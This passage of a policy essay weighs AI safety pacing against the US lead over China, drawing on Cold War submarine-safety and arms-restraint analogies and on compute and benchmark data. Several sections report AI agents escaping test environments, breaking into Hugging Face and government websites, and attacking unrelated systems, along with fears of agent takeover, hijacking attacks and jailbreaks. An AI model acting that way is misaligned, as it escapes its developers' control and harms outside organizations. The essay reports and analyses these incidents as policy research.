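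The time submarines lost to SUBSAFE work could well have exceeded the time saved by preventing sinkings. If SUBSAFE took up a quarter of overhaul time, or 10 percent of each submarine's life, it would keep eight submarines in a fleet of 80 in the yard at any moment, a loss of 48 submarine-years every six years. Between 1945 and 1963, the Navy lost three submarines to accidents, or one every six years, and preventing one such loss would save perhaps 20 submarine-years. This comparison leaves out the lives of the crew and the value of being able to dive deeper. The Navy limited how deep its submarines could dive after the *Thresher* sank, and certification let them use their full abilities again.

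Competition with the Soviet Union soon put pressure on the program. In 1967, Admiral Thomas Moorer told a congressman that "urgent operational commitments" sometimes made the Navy defer part of the safety work. The USS *Scorpion*, one of the submarines affected, received a shortened overhaul that year, and the Navy did not expect to certify it fully until 1974. It sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard.

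Bradley thinks the neglected safety work was the most likely reason the *Scorpion* sank. A former *Scorpion* officer rejected this in U.S. Naval Institute Proceedings (1998). He wrote that the submarine had been in good condition, that its crew had proposed the shorter overhaul, and that the new safety systems might not have mattered at the shallow depth where he believed the accident began. He agreed that many in the force thought overhauls took too long. Because the official cause is still unknown, the case is good evidence that competition can erode a safety standard, but not that this erosion sank the submarine.

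Sullivan counts 16 submarines that the Navy lost outside combat between 1915 and 1963, and only one, the *Scorpion*, in the next forty years. No SUBSAFE-certified submarine sank in that time. The naval historian Samuel Cox warns in *U.S. Navy Non-Combat Submarine Losses and Major Accidents* (2018) that such totals depend on what counts as a loss. The earlier period also includes primitive boats from before World War II. But even at the rate of 1945 to 1963, the Navy would have lost six or seven submarines in the forty years after 1963.

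The Soviet record was much worse. Ølgaard (1996), in *Accidents in Nuclear Ships*, found credible reports of 35 Soviet or Russian accidents and five American ones. Two American nuclear submarines, including the *Thresher*, and three Soviet ones lay on the seabed after accidents during operations. The Soviet Union built more nuclear submarines than the United States, but nowhere near seven times as many. Ølgaard cautions that some of his information may be wrong, since navies have reason to play down accidents and their critics to exaggerate them.

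SUBSAFE can explain only part of the difference, because several of the Soviet accidents involved reactors, which it does not cover. The US Navy regulated reactors under a separate, equally strict program, so the comparison concerns American safety practice as a whole.

Soviet designers built a submarine, the *Komsomolets*, that could dive below 3,000 feet, far deeper than the best American submarines, according to Montgomery's *The Komsomolets Disaster*. In April 1989 a high-pressure air line burst in its aft compartment and fed a fire that spread through the cable passages. The crew brought the submarine to the surface, but it sank about six hours after the fire began, and 42 of the 69 men died. It was the only one of its class, so the Soviet navy no longer had a submarine that could dive that deep.

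### Did safety keep the American fleet in port?

A CIA memorandum from about 1970 reports that the Soviet Union had about 60 nuclear attack submarines, slightly more than the United States, and that its attack submarines spent seven times as many days on distant patrol as in 1963. This gives some support to the idea that safety rules badly handicapped the American fleet, since one would expect the Soviet Union to have kept more of its submarines at sea if they had. But the Soviet navy had been building quickly from a low level, and the memorandum does not connect the increase to delays in American shipyards.

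American missile submarines were busiest in the same years that the Navy was spending heavily on SUBSAFE. Their patrols peaked at 131 in 1967 (Kristensen 2009, *U.S. Strategic Submarine Patrols Continue at Near Cold War Tempo*). Soviet patrols peaked at 102 in 1984 (Kristensen, *Russian SSBN Fleet*). A 1978 article for the U.S. Naval Institute estimated that the Soviet navy kept about 15 percent of its missile submarines on continuous ocean patrol. American Ohio-class submarines, which entered service in the 1980s, spend 50 to 60 percent of their time on patrol.

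That gap has more to do with crewing, submarine design and readiness policy than with safety. Each Ohio-class submarine has two crews that take turns, and the U.S. Navy designed the class for long patrols. The Soviet navy chose to keep most of its ships in port and ready them during a crisis. The CIA's *The Readiness of Soviet Naval Forces* estimates that about 10 percent of the Soviet navy's major surface ships and submarines were immediately available. It also describes poor training and a shortage of experienced sailors, although the heads of the Pentagon's intelligence agencies thought the assessment was too negative.

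The figures do show that a fleet can be very active under strict certification. They also suggest that the timing of safety requirements affects how disruptive they are. SUBSAFE was most disruptive when yards had to replace pipes in existing submarines, whereas the designers of the Ohio class knew the requirements from the start. An AI developer that plans its safety tests before training a model should likewise lose less time than one that has to add them to a finished product.

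The United States could easily see that Soviet submarines were at sea, and the Soviet navy could not have kept a sinking that killed dozens secret forever. No one knows whether freedom from such rules would have helped the Soviet navy in a war, because the two fleets never fought. Neither side's submarine accidents came close to removing its nuclear deterrent.

### How far the cases apply to AI

All three examples come from the Cold War, which the United States won mostly for reasons unrelated to biological weapons or submarine safety, such as the failure of the Soviet economy. We also can't know how the Cold War would have gone without the restraint. A skeptic could choose other examples. From 1919 to 1932, British governments planned their defense spending on the assumption that no major war would come for ten years. Germany was secretly developing tanks and aircraft for part of that time,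 and Britain entered World War II less prepared than it might have been. Britain's restraint was meant to save money rather than improve safety, but it did help a rival.

Governments' choice of what to restrain also creates a selection effect. Nixon gave up biological weapons, which his generals had little use for, and kept the nuclear arsenal that made them unnecessary. As with the laws of war, governments seem most willing to accept limits when they have little to lose. The biological weapons case is therefore a fair guide to giving up an AI application of doubtful military value, but a poor one to giving up frontier AI.

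Those who think AI is different usually mention its speed. Nuclear weapons designed in 1958 still worked in 1962, so the United States could tolerate starting its atmospheric tests eight months late. In AI, eight months is longer than the six-month lead that Gan assumes in his model of a pause, and a rival that prepared in secret for that long might take the lead. This objection is sound for moratoriums but weaker against tests that a developer can run while it builds a model.

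AI also has far more economic value than biological weapons. No company lost customers when the United States stopped making them, and a rival has more reason to cheat when a technology is worth more. But submarines that carry nuclear missiles were among the most valuable weapons the United States had, and the Navy still refused to send new ones to sea without certification. A technology's value is a much stronger reason to keep it than to skip checking that it works, because an accident also does more damage when more depends on the system.

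The strongest form of the objection is that a lead in AI could be decisive, as in race models where the winner gets everything. During the Cold War, a country that fell behind in one technology was still safe from conquest as long as it could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The United States and China can both still retaliate, which limits what either could gain from better AI. That protection would disappear if an AI system could find hidden submarines or disable missiles before launch, and none of the three cases involved a technology that could do either.

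## How far ahead the United States is and what explains the gap

In 2026, estimates put the best American AI models two to nine months ahead of the best Chinese ones. The United States also had an estimated seven to nine times as much computing power as China. Most of the model estimates compare open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed models, which outsiders can use only through their developers. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so this comparison roughly measures the gap between the two countries.

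### How many months?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the time since a public closed model first matched the best open-weight model's score. On December 3, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the model's weights on November 4, and it will grow by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

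This kind of estimate is based on past results. By December the leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, and Raschka's calculation doesn't show how long Moonshot will take to reach that score. It also leaves out unreleased models, which American companies may have used to reach the same scores earlier.

The research group Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026 (*Open-weight models*). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reaches a similar estimate from the length of the tasks that models can complete. Closed models handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones do, and that length has been doubling every 5.5 months, which makes the lag about 4.4 months. Faster progress would shorten the lag even if the difference in ability stayed the same. If the doubling time fell to three months, the lag would be only 2.4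 months.

Chinese models do worse on tests that their developers haven't seen. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the model was about as good as American models released two months earlier. On its own tests, some of them secret, CAISI (2026) found the model similar to GPT-5, which was eight months old. *How far behind are open models?* finds the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with a lag of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten on private ones. This may be because developers tune their models to well-known tests, or because the questions end up in the training data.

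Percentages are even harder to interpret. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. CAISI found a gap of that size on a mathematics test, where DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100 percent. On a secret programming test, however, DeepSeek scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. Good models get similar scores on an easy test even if their abilities differ. CAISI's combined scale avoids this problem by estimating the difficulty of each task along with the ability of each model. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50 percent chance of solving.

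In cybersecurity, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had found a lag of four to seven months with slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

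The lag in months can hide a large difference in what the models can do. In July, the two governments' institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best American models.

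In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations because of its hacking ability. It scored 57 percent on a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The best publicly available American model in that comparison scored 41 percent, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent. Estimates based on public models therefore understated the American lead in this area. They may also understate China's position, since Chinese labs have unreleased models too, but outsiders know even less about those.

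### Nine times the compute

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organization Forethought, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the analyst Dan Wang puts the ratio at about seven and the US lead in models at six to nine months. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States had about 75 percent of AI supercomputer performance and China 15 percent, a ratio of five. That study counted machines by location, but companies can rent computers in other countries.

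The gap also shows in individual data centers. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia has compute equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. The estimate combines chip sales with the site's power capacity, which Cottier and Bye estimated from satellite images of its cooling equipment. Only two other Chinese sites they reviewed are likely to match or slightly exceed it. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much compute. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the Huawei site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

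The United States has nine times as much compute as China but leads by only months, partly because many American companies share the chips and use a large part of them to serve customers. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimated in 2025 that Google had about 15 percent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10 percent and DeepSeek barely 1 percent, and warned that China could catch up by concentrating its chips in a single project. Parrack puts a leading American lab's compute advantage over a Chinese counterpart at about 3.5 to 1.

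Research also speeds up more slowly than compute grows, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack thinks 3.5 times the compute may make research about 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square root of 3.5. At that rate, a lab needs about four times the compute to double its research speed.

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that a country may need only enough compute for the largest training runs to compete, just as a smaller nuclear arsenal can be enough for deterrence. It judged that China had enough chips to match the leading American runs of the time, which used about 100,000 chips each. But it expected a single frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030 if trends continued, which would make China's overall shortage matter more.

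### Chips, money and talent

Export controls on chips and chip-making machines are the most common explanation for China's shortage of compute. Nvidia produces roughly 25 times as much total compute as Huawei, China's leading chip designer, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). One bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028.

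Nvidia was far ahead before export controls began, so the controls can't explain the whole gap. Chinese chips also have worse software, which Epoch AI describes as "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable." Epoch expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips whenever they can get them. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reports that using Huawei's chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model. DeepSeek would probably have avoided that delay if Nvidia's best chips had been freely available.

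The controls have also had large gaps. Chinese companies can rent computers abroad that they aren't allowed to import. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts this remote capacity at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is some 12 times the capacity of Huawei's Inner Mongolian site. Washington can also create gaps by approving chip sales. Before the H200 sales that Trump approved in December 2025, the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that exporting three million of those chips in 2026 would give China more AI compute than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029.

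According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the US government and American AI companies moved against smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and the copying of American models in November 2026. Parekh expects the American lead to grow from between three and six months to about nine. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, forecasts a lead of up to nine months. Raschka's estimate of a three-month lead came too soon after the changes to test either forecast.

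Chinese companies also have less money. Brookings blames export controls and limited capital for the shortage of compute at Chinese labs, especially start-ups. Alibaba, one of the biggest Chinese investors in AI, plans to spend more than $53 billion over three years, while Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025. Revenue adds to the American advantage, because a company with many paying customers can buy more chips. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs may also be able to train models directly on feedback from users.

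Wang says many Chinese researchers move to the United States for higher salaries, more compute and talented colleagues. But China still has enough researchers at home to build strong models. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's papers had never left China to study or work.

### Learning from American models

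A developer can also catch up through distillation, which means sending a stronger model a huge number of questions and training its own model to produce similar answers. This costs much less than discovering how to get good answers in the first place, but a developer that relies on it will find it easier to catch up with the leader than to overtake it.

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that Chinese officials had defended it in July talks as a standard technique.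 An American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Both sides have reason to slant their accounts, and nobody has published a measurement of how much distillation contributed. The amount affects how real the American lead is. Parrack calls that lead "functionally illusory" if China can close most of the gap overnight by distilling models or stealing their weights.

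The Decoder suggests that distillation might explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. One possible reason is that American companies block many requests for help with hacking, which leaves rivals with fewer good answers to copy. If so, a safeguard against misuse also protects the American lead, contrary to the claim that such constraints are a handicap. But the evidence is mixed. Epoch AI found a longer lag in cybersecurity than in general ability, while CAISI found GLM-5.2 about four months behind on cybersecurity and six months behind overall.

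### Do lighter safety rules explain China's progress?

Analysts who explain the gap rarely mention safety rules. Brookings, Wang and Parekh point to chips, money, talent and distillation. Anthropic, which favors stricter controls on China and would profit from them, says the lead in 2028 will depend on chips, distillation and how fast democracies adopt AI. Of the major arguments, Zhang's point about weak privacy and copyright enforcement comes closest to crediting lighter rules, but it concerns data rather than safety.

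The timing of changes in the gap doesn't fit a large effect of safety law either. According to *How far behind are open models?*, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when no American state had a frontier safety law in force. California's SB 53 took effect a year later. Epoch AI estimated a three-month gap before the law and a four-month gap after it, although a safety handicap should have made the gap smaller. This is weak evidence, since SB 53 is a light law, a one-month change could be noise, and the supply of chips changed over the same period.

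### What Chinese law restricts

China's 2023 rules on generative AI, with their security assessments and algorithm registration, apply to services that companies offer to the public in mainland China. By the end of 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China had registered 302 such services. The rules exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public there, so they mostly delay product launches rather than research.

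A 2024 Chinese technical standard requires AI developers to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, from political subversion to discrimination and stolen trade secrets. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of a set of acceptable ones. Developers must also sample their training data and reject any source in which more than 5 percent of the material is illegal or harmful. Since September 2025, another Chinese rule has required visible labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and hidden labels in the files.

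These requirements can take a long time to meet. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that its model failed the first review for unclear reasons and that the whole process took months. One company's experience can't establish the average delay, but even two months would be much longer than the three to six days implied by Alexander's estimate for American testing and disclosure rules.

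| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Launching a public chatbot | Needs a security assessment and registration | Needs no general approval |
| Political content | Must uphold "core socialist values" | The Constitution protects most of it |
| Labels on AI-generated content | National rules require them | No national law requires them |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Mostly voluntary | California makes the largest developers publish their approach |

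American companies therefore have more freedom to decide what their models tell the public and when to launch them, though the US government can also intervene, as it did when it forced the withdrawal of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026. Chinese companies, however, are freer to build and release a model without checking whether it could help someone make a weapon.

Chinese AI companies have made some safety promises. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, alongside OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. That December, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed domestic commitments on safety teams, testing and transparency. Few have published test results; Anthropic counted three labs out of 13.

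Chinese labs' safety practices may be changing. In August 2026, Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights and said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

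### Safety tests of Chinese and American models

Official tests find weaker safeguards in Chinese models, but not in every respect. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests for help with hacking, even with a public jailbreak. It refused none of the ten tasks that involved building a working attack without an openly malicious purpose. It answered sensitive questions about biology less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. The joint British and American test found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

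Other evaluators may have judged GLM-5.2 more harshly because they framed their requests differently. The model refused none of the nonprofit SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking or dual-use biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Just Security counts five CAISI reports on Chinese models since January 2025 and calls the models' safeguards "consistently weak." That description fit the DeepSeek model that complied with 94 percent of malicious requests in 2025. GLM-5.2's refusals in CAISI's tests suggest some improvement since then, though a different company makes it and CAISI used different questions.

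GLM-5.2 also did fairly well against hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads. None of the publicly known attacks worked on it. When CAISI searched for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones.

CAISI's method puts Chinese models at some disadvantage. CAISI ran downloaded copies on its own servers, without any filters the Chinese companies may use on their own services, but tested American models with the extra filters that developers include in the public versions. This is still a realistic test of misuse, because an attacker can download a Chinese model as easily as CAISI did and then undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, found in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced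 Cyber Capabilities* that attackers could usually get around Z.ai's newer protections with simple techniques.

CAISI also has a political role. It describes itself as a key part of efforts to advance American leadership in AI, and the Trump administration directed it to evaluate Chinese models. Because UK AISI took part in the Kimi K3 test, that result is harder to dismiss as an American argument against a competitor.

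These tests measure whether a model helps people do harm, not whether its developer can control it. Several of the best-documented failures of control in 2026 were American. Parrack lists OpenAI agents that escaped their test environments, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and got into government websites in the United States and Australia. Chinese labs may have had similar incidents without disclosing them, so the two countries' records can't be compared fairly. But the main danger in the race models comes from the winner's own system, and better safeguards against misuse don't make the American programs safer in that respect.

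### How much of Europe's lag began before its AI law

People who warn against regulating AI usually cite Europe. The EU has a comprehensive AI law and no company at the level of OpenAI or Anthropic. Its best-known model developer is France's Mistral.

Most of the gap between the United States and Europe predates the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and whose duties for general-purpose models began a year later. Stanford's AI Index counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from European ones. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, reported in 2024 that about 70 percent of foundation models since 2017 had come from the United States. He traced Europe's weakness in technology to the internet boom of the 1990s and blamed fragmented markets and scarce venture capital as well as regulation. He also noted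 that no EU company founded from scratch in the previous fifty years was worth more than €100 billion. In 2014, four years before the GDPR took effect, Google bought DeepMind, a London company that was probably Europe's strongest AI lab.

Countries outside the AI Act have also fallen behind. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* finds that Britain, Japan and Germany, all once strong in supercomputing, now have only marginal roles. Britain has left the EU and has no general AI statute, and Japan's 2025 AI law contains no penalties. All three lack a company with the money and computers of Google or Microsoft.

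European law has still had drawbacks. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023, and the patent research that VoxEU described suggests that privacy law reduced AI invention. Companies may also have avoided Europe because they expected the AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021. The law could therefore make it harder for Europe to catch up, even though it didn't cause Europe to fall behind.

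### What a comparison of three can't settle

Comparing the United States, China and Europe can't establish whether regulation holds back AI, because the three also differ in capital, chips, talent, language and market size. Europe regulates AI more than the United States does and is behind it, which suggests that regulation does harm, but China reviews chatbots before launch and is ahead of Europe. The comparison can't isolate the effect of regime type either, since China is the only autocracy of the three. Britain and Japan show that a country can fall behind without a strict AI law, but they can't show that such a law would have done them no harm.

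National rankings also depend on a handful of companies. Raschka found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier on December 3. Among models that anyone can download, China was about three months ahead of the United States. American closed models were ahead of everyone else's under the same laws. The difference comes largely from business strategy, because the strongest American labs keep their best models closed.

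## Whether the United States could slow frontier AI and keep its lead

The United States leads in frontier AI by somewhere between two and nine months, so it could not stop improving its models for long and stay ahead. Pacing would be less drastic because American companies would keep training better models, only more slowly. They also have far more compute than their Chinese competitors, but whether they could stay ahead would depend on how much they slowed down and how fast Chinese companies moved.

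### Amodei's plan and his speed limit

In his September essay, Amodei writes that a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little from the weak models of the time about the dangers of stronger ones. He changed his mind because AI systems were starting to help build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems unrelated to their task. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet, and he thinks an extra year or two of alignment work would greatly reduce the risk.

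His plan has three steps, which need not happen in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Amodei says some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.
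3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

In November, Amodei (2026) turned this into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block risky training. It would also make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

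The wait would delay research by less than its full length, because researchers could keep using the older model. If the new model would make research k times as fast as the old one does, a wait of w months sets the developer back by

w × (1 − 1/k) months.

A three-month wait would delay research by one month if the new model would speed it up by half, and by two months if the model would triple its speed. A company that trained two such models a year would therefore lose two to four months annually, which is a lot for a country with a narrow lead. The delay is longest when AI is doing most of the research, which is also when Amodei most wants the rule.

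Anthropic has a commercial stake in these proposals. The Decoder reports that the company filed a draft for a stock market listing in June. Anthropic already lets evaluators in, so rules requiring them would burden its competitors more, and tighter chip controls would weaken its Chinese rivals. The speed limit is harder to explain as self-interest, because Anthropic has the highest-scoring public model and would be among the first companies to wait. Amodei acknowledges that people accuse the company of regulatory capture, or shaping rules to benefit itself.

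### What a 3.5-fold compute edge would pay for

Parrack takes it for granted that pacing is good for safety and asks only whether the United States can afford it. In his version of pacing, companies might cap the compute they spend on research while they keep selling AI to customers. His estimate for a leading American lab, 1.9 times a Chinese lab's speed with 3.5 times the compute, roughly follows a square-root rule:

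research speed ∝ √(research compute).

The American lab needs only as much research compute as the Chinese lab to match its speed. That is 1/3.5, or 29 percent, of the American lab's compute, so it could use the other 71 percent for safety and security. Parrack also suggests that it could use twice as much compute for research as its rival. That would take 57 percent of its compute and make its research about 1.4 times as fast as the rival's, leaving 43 percent for safety and security.

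The 29 percent figure doesn't depend on the square-root rule, because two equally capable labs with equal compute should move equally fast under any rule. The estimate of how much the American lab would slow down does depend on it. Under that rule, cutting the lab's research compute by 71 percent would make its research 47 percent slower, but nobody has measured the relationship between compute and research speed well enough to be sure of that number.

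These shares are close to what some advocates of pacing want. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give the example of a company that devotes 64 percent of its compute to improving its models and 19 percent to serving customers. They would reduce the research share to 19 percent and shift most of the difference to customers. A company with 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese lab could make that cut and still have about as much research compute as the lab, even if the lab devoted 64 percent of its chips to research.

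Larsen and Dean estimate that a slightly tighter cap of 15 percent, starting in January 2027, would delay the takeoff of automated AI research by a year. The American company would then have about four fifths of the Chinese lab's research compute and nine tenths of its speed. They think one year is probably too short to prevent AI systems from taking over, and want governments to use that year to agree on something more lasting.

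Another proposal would slow American companies by far more than a 3.5-fold compute advantage could offset. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest that companies might have to use at least 70 percent of their compute to run models for outside users and 25 percent for safety research that they publish, leaving only 5 percent for making models more capable. Against a Chinese lab that used 64 percent of its compute for research, an American company would have about a quarter as much research compute and progress about half as fast.

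Parrack adds that the United States would have an advantage even if the two countries' models were equally good, because it could run far more copies of them. Suppose China has one unit of compute and the United States has nine. If each country used half a unit for research, the United States would have 8.5 units left to run AI models and China would have 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. If four American companies each used half a unit for research, the ratio would be 14 to 1.

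### If China pools its chips or export controls fail

Parrack raises the objection that China might pool its compute into a single project while the United States can't, leaving one American company to compete against it. If the leading American company had a fifth of the country's compute, it would have 1.8 times China's total. It could then match a project that used half of China's compute with 28 percent of its own chips, and one that used all of China's compute with 56 percent. A company with only a tenth of American compute could not match a project that used all of China's. But such a project would leave China's businesses and armed forces without AI, which is hard to sustain for long.

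Parrack also objects that export controls might fail. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares the national compute ratio under two policies. If the Trump administration lets Chinese companies rent chips through American cloud companies, the ratio falls from 7 to 1 in 2027 to between 5 to 1 and 3 to 1 by 2030, depending on how many chips China makes itself. If the United States strictly enforces its controls, the ratio reaches 12 to 1 in 2027 and ends up between 5 to 1 and 17 to 1 in 2030.

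If the leading American lab's edge shrank in proportion under the looser policy, it would fall from 3.5 to 2.5 or 1.5, with these results:

| Compute edge of the leading American lab | Speed if it uses everything for research | Share needed to match its Chinese rival | Share left for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 1.9 times the rival's | 29% | 71% |
| 2.5 | 1.6 times | 40% | 60% |
| 1.5 | 1.2 times | 67% | 33% |
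| 1 | Equal | 100% | None |

Chip policy can therefore reduce the American lead, and with it the room for safety measures, more than most safety rules would. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* gives an even wider range, listing Scott Alexander's estimates that the ratio of American to Chinese compute could be anywhere from 30 to 1 down to 1.7 to 1, depending on export controls. At 1.7 to 1, the leading American company might have less compute than its Chinese counterpart, and so no lead to give up for safety.

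Rhodium Group describes a view common among supporters of strict controls, that the United States can slow down without losing its lead only if it also slows China. Parrack's figures are evidence against this view at today's compute ratio, but they support it better for 2030, when the ratio might be 3 to 1.

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November, argued that tighter controls would push China to make its own chips sooner. In Rhodium Group's figures, the U.S. advantage in 2030 is 5 to 1 both under loose controls with slow Chinese chip production and under strict controls with fast production. If the strict controls caused the faster production, the United States would be no better off in 2030, although its advantage would have been much larger in the years before.

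A long slowdown would also give China's chip industry time to grow. AI Futures Project expected China to make significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if the United States enforced its controls poorly, and in the late 2030s if it enforced them well. It also conceded that China would be in a strong position if AI did not begin to speed up AI development until the 2030s. The United States would still have a large compute advantage after a one-year delay, but might not after a five-year delay.

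### If Chinese companies copy or steal American models

Matching a rival's research speed is not enough to keep a lead if the rival can also copy. Suppose an American lab at full speed makes one month of progress each month. A Chinese lab with 1/3.5 of the compute makes 0.53 months of progress through its own research and also absorbs a tenth of the remaining gap, through distillation and published work. The gap stops changing when both advance at the same rate, so

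1 = 0.53 + 0.1 × gap,

which gives a gap of 4.7 months. If the American lab halves its research compute, its speed falls to 0.71 and the gap settles at 1.7 months.

| Chinese lab's situation | Eventual US lead at full speed | Eventual US lead with half the research compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times less compute, absorbs a tenth of the gap a month | 4.7 months | 1.7 months |
| 3.5 times less compute, absorbs a fifth | 2.3 months | 0.9 months |
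| 1.5 times less compute, absorbs a tenth | 1.8 months | None |

The rates of copying are assumptions, but as in Gan's model, pacing narrows the lead without ending it unless the American lab progresses more slowly than the Chinese lab does through its own research. The lead also takes time to shrink, and in the first case it is still 2.6 months after a year of pacing.

In the same example, the Chinese lab also slows down, eventually to a total of 0.71 months of progress per month, because it has less to copy. Lifland and colleagues give this as a reason for the United States to start alone, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distill or steal. *America First* makes a similar argument but presents it as speculation. Its author wants someone to measure how much of each foreign model's ability comes from American models. If the share is small, Chinese companies could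 continue at nearly full speed.

The same essay suggests that American companies could release new models more slowly while continuing to improve them in private. That would deprive Chinese companies of models to copy and might even increase the American lead. But it would do little about loss of control, because a system can escape its makers before anyone releases it.

Theft of the newest model would do more damage than distillation, cutting the lead from 4.7 months to zero in a day. Six months later, an American lab that kept racing would have rebuilt a lead of 2.1 months, while one that had halved its research compute and prevented the theft would have a lead of 3.3 months. After a year, the racing lab would have the larger lead, 3.3 months against 2.6. A slowdown that prevents one theft therefore leaves the lab further ahead only for a while, and a permanent slowdown would need to prevent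 further thefts to keep that advantage.

Pacing protects models only if companies use the time to improve their security. Parrack thinks companies are not on track to withstand a foreign government's spies and would probably need help from their own government.

He also considers what would happen if the United States lost its lead by accident. An American lab that returned to full speed with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese rival would, by the square-root rule, gain 0.87 months on its rival each month and make up a two-month deficit in about ten weeks. But the lab would first have to know it was behind, which is difficult if the best Chinese model is secret. It would also have to catch up before its rival's AI sped up Chinese research by more than the extra American chips could offset.

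### What accidents already cost

A fair estimate of how much pacing would slow developers has to account for the time they lose when they go too fast. Parrack reports that failed training runs, forced pauses and a release that OpenAI canceled in September have delayed the company by weeks to months. OpenAI has also notified more than 100 organizations of misbehavior by its agents. Parrack concludes that a steadier pace might not slow the United States at all.

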